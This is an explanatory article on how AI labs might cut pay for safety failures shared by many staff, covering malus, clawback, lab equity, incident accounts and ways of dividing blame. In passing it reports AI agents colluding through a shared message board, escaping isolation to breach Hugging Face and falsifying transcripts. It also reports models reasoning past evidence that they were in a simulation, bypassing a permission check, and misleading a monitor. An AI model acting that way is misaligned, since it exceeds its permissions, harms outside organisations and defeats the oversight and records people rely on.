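# Individual and collective pay penalties for safety failures shared by many staff at an AI lab

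## What does it mean to cut pay for a shared safety failure?

Banks and other employers sometimes withhold or take back part of an employee's pay after something goes badly wrong. A frontier AI lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) could do the same after a safety failure. Deciding whose pay to cut is fairly simple if one person broke a rule, but much harder if the failure resulted from many small decisions by researchers, engineers, policy staff and leaders, none of which looked serious at the time.

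In a hypothetical case, a lab is about to release an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a customer's computers. The training team notices that the agent sometimes works around a permission check, and logs the fault as low priority. The evaluation team tests for this behaviour, finds it rare, and does not retest when a newer version of the model arrives. The policy team copies the result into the risk report without recording which version was tested. The infrastructure team, short of computing capacity, sets the monitor to inspect one in a hundred of the agent's actions instead of all of them. The head of deployment reads the report and signs the release. A month later the agent copies patient records out of a hospital's system, and the monitor misses it.

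If any one of the four teams had done its part properly, the leak would probably not have happened. Fifty people work in those teams, and nearly all of them can truthfully point to someone else's check that should have caught the problem. Should the lab cut everyone's pay, the head of deployment's, or that of the few people who made the four errors?

### The terms

Variable pay is pay beyond salary that depends on results or discretion, such as bonuses and some share awards. Suppose an engineer in the invented lab earns a salary of $300,000 and variable pay of $60,000, all of it as a bonus. The bonus comes from a bonus pool, a sum the lab sets aside for a group and divides among its members. If the fifty people share a pool of $3 million, the average bonus is $60,000. Cutting the pool by a fifth after the leak would lower the average to $48,000.

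Malus means reducing or cancelling pay that the employer has awarded but not yet paid out. Suppose the lab pays half of the engineer's $60,000 in March and defers the other half for two years. If the leak comes to light in the first year, the lab can cancel the deferred $30,000. Clawback means recovering pay that the employee already has, which here would be the $30,000 paid in March. This is much harder, because the engineer may have spent the money, will have paid tax on it, and may work somewhere else by then. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, also bars employers from taking back wages they have already paid, an obstacle that malus mostly avoids.

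### Three designs

| Design | What triggers the penalty | Who pays | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective penalty | A failure of a kind that the scheme covers | Every member of a group | That the failure happened, and who belonged to the group |
| Reasonable-steps duty | A failure in a senior manager's area | That manager | The failure, the manager's responsibility for the area, and the lack of reasonable steps to prevent it |
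| Named-individual accountability | A bad outcome for which one person agreed in advance to answer | That person | In the strict form, only that the outcome occurred while the person held the role |

Collective penalties and strict named-individual accountability require almost the same proof. Under both, the lab can cut pay without showing that anyone behaved badly. Only the reasonable-steps duty depends on conduct, so only it calls for an investigation. In the invented case, the investigator would have to ask what the head of deployment knew about the old test result, and whether a competent person in that job would have checked the version.

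The reasonable-steps duty, formally called the duty of responsibility, comes from the Senior Managers Regime, the UK rules that give senior people in financial firms documented responsibilities and personal duties. A regulator brings the case, carries the burden of proof, and may fine, censure or ban the manager. The manager's bonus falls only if separate rules link pay to the duty. Under such rules, large UK banks must be able to apply malus and clawback to the variable pay of senior staff and others who take significant risks. AI labs have no equivalent regulator, so a lab that wanted this design would have to write the test into its own share and bonus terms and decide who applies it. A board judging its own chief executive is in a different position from an outside regulator with powers to demand documents.

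### Responsibility and incentive

Three ideas recur in arguments about these designs. The first, diffusion of responsibility, is people's tendency to feel or take less responsibility when others share it. In the invented case, the evaluation team may let an old test stand because the policy team will read the report anyway. Diffusion affects how people think about their work before the failure happens.

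The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. It arises after a failure, when someone has to assign blame. It can arise even if every employee felt fully responsible throughout, because the four errors caused the leak only in combination.

Free-riding means leaving effort to others because its benefits are shared. An evaluator who spends a weekend repeating the test gives up the whole weekend, while the extra work protects the bonuses of fifty people. The evaluator may know whose job the test is and still decide that repeating it is not worth the weekend.

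A weaker feeling of responsibility can therefore occur without a weaker financial incentive, and vice versa. An engineer whose shares have all vested, and who expects no penalty, may still worry about an old test result. A colleague with $30,000 of deferred bonus at stake may sincerely believe that safety is the policy team's job. Pay penalties change the incentive directly, but their effect on the feeling is much less certain. A cut across the whole group might persuade people that they share responsibility for the outcome, or it might confirm to them that nobody in particular is responsible.

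### How AI labs pay their staff

At AI labs, equity (a stake in the company) is probably a better place to start than bonuses, the natural starting point for banks, because so much of the pay is in equity. It usually comes as stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) or restricted stock units (RSUs, promises of shares at a later date). Both normally vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments over several years for as long as the employee stays.

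Vesting determines which kind of penalty is possible. Suppose an engineer receives 4,000 RSUs that vest in equal quarterly instalments over four years, and the lab discovers a failure after eighteen months. The engineer already owns 1,500 shares, which the lab could recover only by clawback. The other 2,500 have not vested, so the lab could cancel them through malus. For each further quarter that a failure stays hidden, another 250 shares vest and malus can no longer cancel them. An engineer who resigns forfeits the unvested shares anyway, so malus on equity cannot penalize people who have already left.

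The 2025 accounts of OpenAI's UK company give a rare breakdown of staff costs into salaries and shares. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reported total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 employees. Shares accounted for £168 million of this, about two thirds, and salaries for £87 million, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. The same article put the previous year's average at £1.1 million per employee. London staff may not be typical of the company, and a share award's cost in the accounts can differ a lot from what the employee eventually gets.

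Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and its awards are larger still. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) values 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion RSUs at the offer price of $83. That is about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, before tax and before the roughly $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise the options. The average is a poor guide to a typical holding, since Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, reported that at least 400 early hires would be worth $100 million or more.

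The RSUs matter most for pay penalties. EconoTimes noted that none of those in the calculation had met their service condition by 19 November, so all were still unvested. At the offer price they were worth about $85 billion, or some $16 million per employee. In principle, malus could cancel all of this if the award terms allow it. Only a clawback could recover money from shares that staff have already sold. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out by June 2026 at US$14 billion.

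The $12,000 average bonus cut in the invented lab looks trivial next to such sums. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price on their first day, which added about $15 million on paper to the average award. An employee with anything like that much equity would hardly notice losing a fifth of a cash bonus, except as a signal of disapproval, so a penalty meant to have a financial effect would have to come out of equity.

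Equity already exposes staff to collective loss. If the hospital leak knocked 10% off the share price, every shareholder on the staff would lose 10%, without any finding against anyone. But those shareholders may also gain from skipping safeguards that slow the company down. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, and EconoTimes reported that safeguards against model theft had delayed Anthropic's frontier training by more than a month. Through their shares, staff at Google DeepMind and Meta have less to lose from a safety failure and less to gain from speed, since they own stock in a parent company that earns most of its revenue from advertising.

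### What the labs have published

A search up to early December 2026 found no published scheme, malus term or clawback term at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI that cuts or recovers pay because of an AI safety failure. Most employment contracts and award agreements are private, so unpublished terms may exist.

More is public about Anthropic than about OpenAI because Anthropic's share prospectus has been public since 26 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* that some of the RSUs promised to chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei depend on their staying at the company and some on the listing. Gerut (2026) added in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that the units vest quarterly over several years after the listing. Neither press account of the prospectus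 mentions a safety condition, but a newspaper could easily leave out any malus or clawback terms in the award agreements.

Gerut also found that Anthropic has a policy of paying all seven co-founders equally and has told investors so. Cutting one founder's award after a failure would break that policy, while cutting all seven awards would make the penalty collective.

Anthropic's board would make the decision. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect a majority of the directors. This should make the board more willing than most to cut a founder's pay. But the company is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which let such companies operate without a fully independent pay committee.

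OpenAI had no public prospectus to compare. Its filing was a confidential draft (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), and in late October Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that people now expected the listing in 2027. An older OpenAI term does show how much control a lab can have over staff equity. Until May 2024, the company's exit papers contained a provision for cancelling the vested equity of departing staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had never used the provision, and the company dropped it. Its purpose was to keep former staff quiet, which if anything works against safety.

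xAI is now part of SpaceX, where the best-known awards carry performance conditions of a different sort. Elon Musk's two grants of restricted shares, 1.3 billion in all, depend on market-value milestones together with a human colony on Mars in one case and data centres in space in the other, Gerut reported. A company willing to make pay depend on a Mars colony could presumably write a safety condition too.

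Since 2023, companies listed on the main US exchanges have had to keep one form of clawback, a policy for recovering executives' incentive pay if the company has to correct its accounts and the original figures led it to pay too much. The policy applies even if the executive was not at fault. But it covers only executive officers, and only pay that depends on financial measures, including the share price. It does not cover RSUs that vest through service alone. The hospital leak would not trigger it either, since a lab can have a serious safety failure without misstating its accounts.

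Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes this arrangement and argues that boards across the industry should add "clear consequences for unauthorized overrides". A pay cut could be one of those consequences, and the holders of the two roles would be obvious candidates for individual accountability. But an override is a single visible act by someone with the power to commit it. In the invented case, nobody overrode anything. The head of deployment followed the process and signed a report in which four teams had each made a small error.

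## How does responsibility for a safety failure spread across an AI lab?

Two real incidents resemble the hospital leak. In July 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. Both companies have since published long accounts of what went wrong, which show in unusual detail how the work behind a safety failure is divided among a lab's staff.

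Such a test takes many people. Somebody writes the tasks, and somebody else sets up the computers where the model attempts them. Others approve the run, set its deadline, watch for trouble and pass on reports of anything odd. At a big lab, different teams usually do these jobs, and outside companies do some of them.

### Roles on paper

Labs describe their safety roles in published frameworks for managing severe risks. Most of these roles are senior, such as the two at Anthropic that make the final judgement on risk assessments. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July breach, a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders assesses models and their safeguards and advises the leadership, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision on a release to the chief executive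 or someone they designate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework relies on internal councils. xAI came closest to naming individuals, with a plan in its 2025 framework to designate a "risk owner" for each of several dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

These arrangements suit a release, which is a single decision that needs a signature. Even then, an advisory group makes blame easy to share, because its members can say they only advised and the chief executive can say the experts approved. The frameworks contain much less about the jobs that mattered in July: who configures a test, who checks the configuration, and who may restart a test after a fault.

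### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks written by outside researchers. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. To get better scores, they found a way to leave one another messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials, private code and some private data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of this.

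METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, the day after a security alert.

OpenAI's technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe at least seven human decisions or omissions, though no human told the agents to attack anyone.

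| When | Decision or omission | Function | What OpenAI has not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May | Gave many agents access to one shared internal service | Research infrastructure | Who approved the design |
| May and June | Rewarded some agents in training for cheating or for probing their surroundings | Model training | Who checked the training tasks |
| Late May | Saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | "An internal team" | Which team, and whom it told |
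| 27 June | Traced an alert to the test and advised that the run did not have to stop | On-call response staff | Who received the advice, and who took the final decision |
| 5–6 July | Repaired the service without grasping what the agents' messages meant | Security team and incident leaders | Why the earlier findings had not reached the leaders |
| 7 July | Restarted the hacking tests | Not stated | Who approved the restart |
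| Throughout | Ran these tests without the monitors that covered many training runs | Not stated | Who decided what to monitor |

On 27 June, the responders worked out that agents were using the service as an improvised message board. On 5 July, the leaders handling an outage of the same service did not know that the board existed. The information was lost somewhere between the on-call staff and those leaders. Perhaps nobody wrote it down, somebody sent it to the wrong place, or a leader received it and did not read it. Each possibility would make a different person responsible, and OpenAI has not said which one happened. The policy team in the invented lab made a smaller version of the same mistake when it left the version number out of the risk report.

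It is even harder to say who was responsible for the restart on 7 July. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, containing damage, notifying outsiders and approving a return to normal, so some of these decisions probably had no clear owner in July. That would weaken the case for any individual penalty, since it's unfair to fault an engineer for not using a power that nobody was sure the engineer had.

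OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts requires the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An investigator could later check whether they complied. But the duty falls on three teams, and a responder who knows that two other teams have received the same alert may wait for one of them to act. The company is building tools to end a test automatically if nobody responds, which would reduce that risk.

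The missing monitors have the best-documented consequences of the seven items. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitors that existed in June would have worked, because OpenAI's staff improved their monitoring techniques during the investigation, when they already knew what to look for.

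Some of the responsibility lies outside the company. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's developers had not meant to include. OpenAI cannot cut those developers' pay, but it could ask why its own staff let agents work for so long, with no safe way to give up, on tasks that none of its models had solved.

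Neither OpenAI document discusses who set the timetable for the tests or whether anyone felt pressure to restart them quickly. This gap matters for a pay scheme because a responder who let the run continue against a cautious manager's advice has behaved very differently from one who knew that the manager wanted results by Friday.

METR's investigation was not meant to fill these gaps. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation process and planned remedies. This left out the sighting in late May, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR added that it had tried not to discourage labs from inviting investigators in future.

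As a result, the public record is much better on the agents than on the staff. METR identified which agent started the main message board and which became its chief organiser, and estimated that the organiser issued about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. The public knows the staff involved only as "an internal team", some on-call staff and some leaders. The technology news site The Decoder listed the questions METR wants future investigations to answer, and these are also mostly about models, training and safeguards. One of them, whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the root causes, comes close to a question about management.

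### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gained access to real organisations' systems. A further search in August found a fourth incident, from January. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

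The same outside partner had built all four tests. In its July report Anthropic named the partner as Irregular and put the open connection down to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed it. The report also lists precautions that either or both could have taken:

- checking every route to the internet before the tests began
- monitoring the logs as the tests ran
- reading the transcripts or network records more thoroughly afterwards.

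Anthropic's instructions to the model did not limit where it could search, and Irregular had given one fictional target the same name as a real company's website.

This comes closer to assigning responsibility than OpenAI's account does, but only to the company as a whole. Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September, which concentrates on how the models reasoned. Its introduction and summary don't identify any employee or internal team as at fault. METR has agreed to investigate these incidents too, for an initial eight weeks, and Anthropic will let its employees share confidential information with the investigators. The investigation may better explain the decisions people made.

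The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four separate model failures. That seems right about the internet connection, and it limits what any pay scheme could do. Anthropic can reduce a supplier's fees or end its contract, but it can cut bonuses only for its own employees who chose the supplier, briefed it and should have checked its work. Those employees may have had less control over the error than someone at the supplier.

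Anthropic's explanation also changed within two months. In July it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). On that view, the people to question were those who arranged and checked the tests. By September it had concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way to keep believing they were in a simulation, and had pursued their task recklessly. On that view, the people who trained the models should be questioned too. If Anthropic had cut bonuses in early August, it would probably have penalised only the evaluation staff, based on an explanation it soon revised. A lab that deferred bonuses could wait for the fuller explanation before deciding whether to reduce them (malus).

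Anthropic searched its models' training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause. It did find more general defects in how it had managed training, which it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By the spring of 2026, its staff were producing training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward) faster than its systems could vet them. Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems. In some cases, automated monitors had correctly flagged an environment, but human reviewers had dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

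A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a warning has made an identifiable decision, which was presumably recorded. Anthropic also asked the owners of its environments to test and fix them during the freeze. So it could penalize individuals for this kind of error. But Anthropic only suspects that flawed environments contributed to the incidents, and nobody has connected a particular dismissal with a particular break-in. The system also produced more environments than it could check, which was not the reviewers' decision.

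Anthropic has another reason not to name people. In its July report, Anthropic invoked a "blameless postmortem culture", a practice common in software engineering and aviation. Investigators ask how the system allowed a mistake and do not punish whoever made it, hoping that staff will then describe their mistakes honestly. This would be hard to combine with a pay penalty based on the same interviews. An engineer who remembers seeing an open network connection in April has good reason to keep quiet if mentioning it could cost them $30,000.

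### Trial and error

Some insiders blame how the companies work in general. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* at the start of October. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). Robinson thinks AI labs should operate more like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026) and called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before releases (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026). Robinson took the summer's incidents as evidence that the industry does not take safety nearly seriously enough (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*).

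If Robinson is right, the advice of 27 June looks less like one person's lapse. At a company that learns by trying things and fixing what breaks, letting a test continue after an odd alert may be normal. Cutting the on-call responder's bonus would then penalise someone for following the norm, and responsibility would belong with the leaders who set or tolerated it. A resignation essay cannot establish this by itself, and Robinson worked in transparency rather than incident response. In August, OpenAI had conceded that the incident "should never have occurred", paused some of its training and moved staff to safety work. But in its published explanation, it attributed the incident to weak safeguards and poor escalation, not to a company-wide habit.

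Robinson's remedy of adding more layers of safeguards should make failures rarer, but it also makes responsibility harder to assign. A failure that gets through five layers involves the people responsible for all five, who can pass the blame around as the four teams could after the hospital leak. OpenAI's plan of "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls has the same drawback. The added safety is worth it, but a lab that adds layers should decide in advance who answers for each one.

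### Code and work that no person wrote

Software companies have usually been able to find out who wrote a faulty line of code, because their records show who made and approved each change. Those records are less useful for this when AI writes the code. Anthropic has said that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase.

Suppose the infrastructure team in the invented lab had asked an AI agent to reduce computing costs. The agent proposes forty changes, one of which sets the monitor to inspect one action in a hundred. An engineer skims the list and approves it. The record contains that engineer's name, but the result also depended on the manager who asked for savings, the colleague who wrote the agent's instructions, the people who trained the agent, and whoever decided that one engineer could review forty changes in an afternoon. Approval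 may be the only step recorded under a person's name, in which case a lab that relied on its records would tend to penalise reviewers.

Anthropic also uses automated review of changes to its infrastructure code before they merge, so an engineer may be relying on one AI system to check another's work. This is probably better than a tired engineer working alone, but it also gives the engineer a defensible reason to look less carefully.

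Even without AI, faults can build up without any one person causing them. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its thinking. It traced the fault to several misconfigurations, and along the way it also found other problems that it blamed on "messy code accumulating over time". OpenAI similarly warned that security gaps can result from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Each engineer who made such a change may have done competent work.

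When agents carry out the work as well as write the code, they can make many decisions between the last human decision and the harm. Anthropic's models worked for about 10 to 34 hours in each of the runs that led to a break-in. At OpenAI, the staff who started the tests on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, which then gave one another work. In a random sample of 30 agents' records, METR found that nine agents had received assignments traceable to a single organiser. No employee chose any of those assignments. But an employee could have foreseen that persistent agents with impossible tasks might misbehave, and an inquiry into staff conduct would do better to examine what staff could have foreseen than what the agents did on a particular evening.

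Agents leave very detailed records, which ought to help, but the records are too long for people to read and some are unreliable. METR estimated that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may be about different logs, but a lab would need to settle this before using the records to cut anyone's pay.

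The investigators also depend on AI. METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. Anthropic's first search, also carried out by an AI agent, missed the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the setting was simulated. A lab could still impose penalties, but an employee facing one could reasonably ask for a person to check the evidence.

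### What current rules require

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has the most detailed public rules on who should be responsible for what inside a lab. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

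Signatories to the Code promise to define responsibilities for severe risks at every level of the company, and the Code separates four kinds. A board committee or a similar independent body is responsible for oversight. Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as a head of research or a head of product, have ownership of it, which includes managing the response to serious incidents. They assign narrower responsibilities to the managers below them. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work and should not also run those activities. Internal or outside auditors provide assurance that the arrangement is adequate.

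Applied to the events of July, this would make the head of research, or someone of similar rank, the owner of the risk from the hacking tests. That is a far clearer answer than "an internal team", and it resembles how UK financial rules allocate duties to senior managers. It would not show who approved the restart unless the executive had also recorded who held that power. The Code sets no personal penalties, and fines under the AI Act fall on the company. But the Code's signs of a healthy attitude to risk include incentives that discourage staff from taking excessive risks, which a signatory could cite in support of a malus term for safety failures.

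American arrangements are newer and much vaguer. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A safety team without the power to stop a test would have made little difference on 27 June, because staff had already investigated the alert and the run still continued. The standards would help more if they required each company to record who can stop a test, who can restart it, and who must be told of a warning before either happens.

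## Can a shared failure be divided into individual shares?

A lab that wants to cut each person's pay in proportion to their part in a failure has to work out how big each part was. Philosophers, judges and computer scientists have proposed several methods, which can give widely different results even in a simple case where three people did exactly the same thing.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson preferred to ask whether each official's act was a cause of the outcome, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion, and rejected the two usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone. The reasonable-steps duty is the pay design closest to Thompson's approach. But Thompson was writing about moral blame, and a penalty might still work as an incentive even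 if it matches blame poorly.

Helen Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, applied the idea to computing. Nobody at a software company makes all the development decisions, separate groups of engineers write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault too. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extended the argument to machine learning. Different groups define a model's task, collect its data, and train, evaluate and monitor it, often passing work back and forth. Many developers also start from a model trained elsewhere, itself the work of many hands. Even so, Cooper and colleagues consider tracing the resulting harms technically difficult but possible.

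Recent work on AI developers has found the same pattern. Some of the product managers interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), usually at larger and more specialised organisations, had done nothing about responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents often use tools built by outside companies, which the main categories of the EU's AI Act don't cover. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that companies may deliberately add parties to the supply chain to obscure who is responsible.

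### The but-for test

Lawyers usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act. In the hospital leak, the errors of all four teams pass this test. So do the decision to hire the evaluator and the hospital's decision to buy the agent. The UK Supreme Court said in *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), a case about insurance claims by businesses that closed during the Covid-19 pandemic, that the test's main inadequacy is that it produces countless false positives like these.

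The test can also miss real causes, especially when several safeguards are missing at once. Suppose that on the night of the leak the monitor was inspecting one action in a hundred and nobody was on call to read its alerts. Fixing only the monitor would not have helped, because nobody would have read the alert, and putting someone on call would not have helped either, because there would have been no alert to read. The engineer who turned down the monitor and the manager who forgot to fill the rota can each truthfully say that their mistake made no difference.

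An inquiry into the Hugging Face breach could face a similar argument. Whoever decided not to monitor the hacking tests could point out that the run continued after the alert of 27 June and argue that another alert would have changed nothing.

The judges in the insurance case gave several examples of the same difficulty. Two hunters shoot a hiker at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. A company's directors vote unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have sufficed. Under the but-for test, nobody in these examples caused the outcome, which the judges thought absurd. They held that an event can be a cause even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient by itself. Fault was irrelevant in the insurance case because the only question was which risks the insurers had agreed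 to cover, but a lab's staff would expect it to matter in a decision to cut their pay. The lab would also have to write into its award terms what kind of contribution is enough for a pay cut.

### Scoring three reviewers

Computer scientists have tried to replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), define an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. An act that was not a cause scores 0. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes scores 1.

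Suppose three reviewers at a lab all approve a release that later goes wrong. If any one of them could have vetoed it, each approval was decisive, so k is 0 and each reviewer scores 1. If stopping the release took two objections, a reviewer's vote would have mattered only if one colleague had objected, so k is 1 and each reviewer scores 1/2.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, gives a different answer. If the three reviewers changed their approvals to objections one at a time, in random order, each reviewer's share would be the probability that their change is the one that stops the release. Under the veto rule, the first change stops it. If the rule requires two objections, the second change does. Each reviewer comes first in two of the six possible orders and second in two, so everyone's share is 1/3 under either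 rule.

Suppose the board sets a total penalty of $90,000 and multiplies it by each reviewer's score. For comparison, the but-for test gives each reviewer a score of 1 or 0.

| Objections needed to stop the release | But-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90,000 each, $270,000 in all | $90,000 each, $270,000 in all | $30,000 each, $90,000 in all |
| Two | Nothing | $45,000 each, $135,000 in all | $30,000 each, $90,000 in all |
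| Three | Nothing | $30,000 each, $90,000 in all | $30,000 each, $90,000 in all |

Only the Shapley value always collects the sum that the board chose. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use it to divide a group's blame, and show that no other method meets three conditions:

- the shares add up to the group's total
- people's names make no difference to their shares
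- someone who adds more to the blame of every possible group gets at least as large a share.

The degree of responsibility was not designed to divide a payment among people. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and they ask whether two people who each score 1/2 for breaking a $100 bottle should pay $50 each. A lab could instead multiply the score by a maximum penalty per person, say $30,000. Each reviewer would then lose $30,000 under the veto rule and $15,000 if two objections were needed. This has some appeal because a reviewer with a veto had more power to prevent the failure. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) also reports evidence that the score roughly matches how people assign responsibility, so staff might find it natural.

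But it creates a bad incentive for whoever writes the approval rules. Raising the number of objections needed to block a release from one to three would cut each reviewer's penalty by two thirds and make dangerous releases harder to stop. Shapley shares avoid that problem when reviewers have equal votes, though adding reviewers still makes each share smaller.

The Shapley value is more informative when people have unequal power. Suppose the chair of the panel can stop a release alone, while the other two reviewers can stop it only by objecting together. The chair's change is the one that stops the release in four of the six orders, so the chair would pay 2/3 of the $90,000, or $60,000, and the others would pay 1/6 each, or $15,000. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the chair scores 1 and the others score 1/2 each.

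A lab would also have to decide what happens to the share of someone who has left. American courts sometimes make each wrongdoer liable for the full damage, so that the victim does not lose out when one of them cannot pay. If one of three equal reviewers had resigned, this approach would raise the penalty for the other two from $30,000 to $45,000 each. A lab has little reason to do this, because a pay cut is meant to penalise staff, not to compensate the hospital.

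### Knowledge, authority and duty

All of these calculations use what people did and what would have happened otherwise, but they don't account for what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

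Suppose a reviewer with a veto thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent will leak data, but approves the release anyway. If it leaks, the reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1 but the degree of blame is only 0.1. If a competent reviewer would have read the training team's log and put the chance at 60%, the blame by that standard is 0.6. A lab that used reviewers' actual beliefs would reward them for not reading the log. Using the beliefs they ought to have had solves this, but somebody then has to decide what a competent reviewer would have known. The formula doesn't provide that answer, and finding it would be most of the work of an investigation into reasonable steps.

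In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, a person's beliefs can greatly change how much blame they get. A committee of seven fails to pass a good bill because five members vote no. One of the five thought each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, and gets a blame score of 0.073. Another, identical except that they put the chance at 40%, gets 0.125 because they had more reason to think action was needed. A lab that copied this method would take the most pay from the employee who had been most worried. Even a member who voted yes gets 0.022, for not having pressured the others. That may be philosophically fair, but a reviewer who had objected to a release would not expect to lose pay over it.

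Sometimes two people together knew enough to prevent a failure, but neither did alone. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) distinguishes people who caused an outcome, perhaps unknowingly, from people who knew enough to prevent it. In one of its games, two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and the bad outcome is a mismatch. The version error in the hospital leak was much like this. If an evaluator tests one version while a colleague releases another, and neither knows the other's choice, either could have avoided the mismatch by luck, but they could have made sure of avoiding it only by talking to each other. This is probably the strongest case for penalising a pair or a team instead of looking for the guilty member, provided they had a practical way to communicate.

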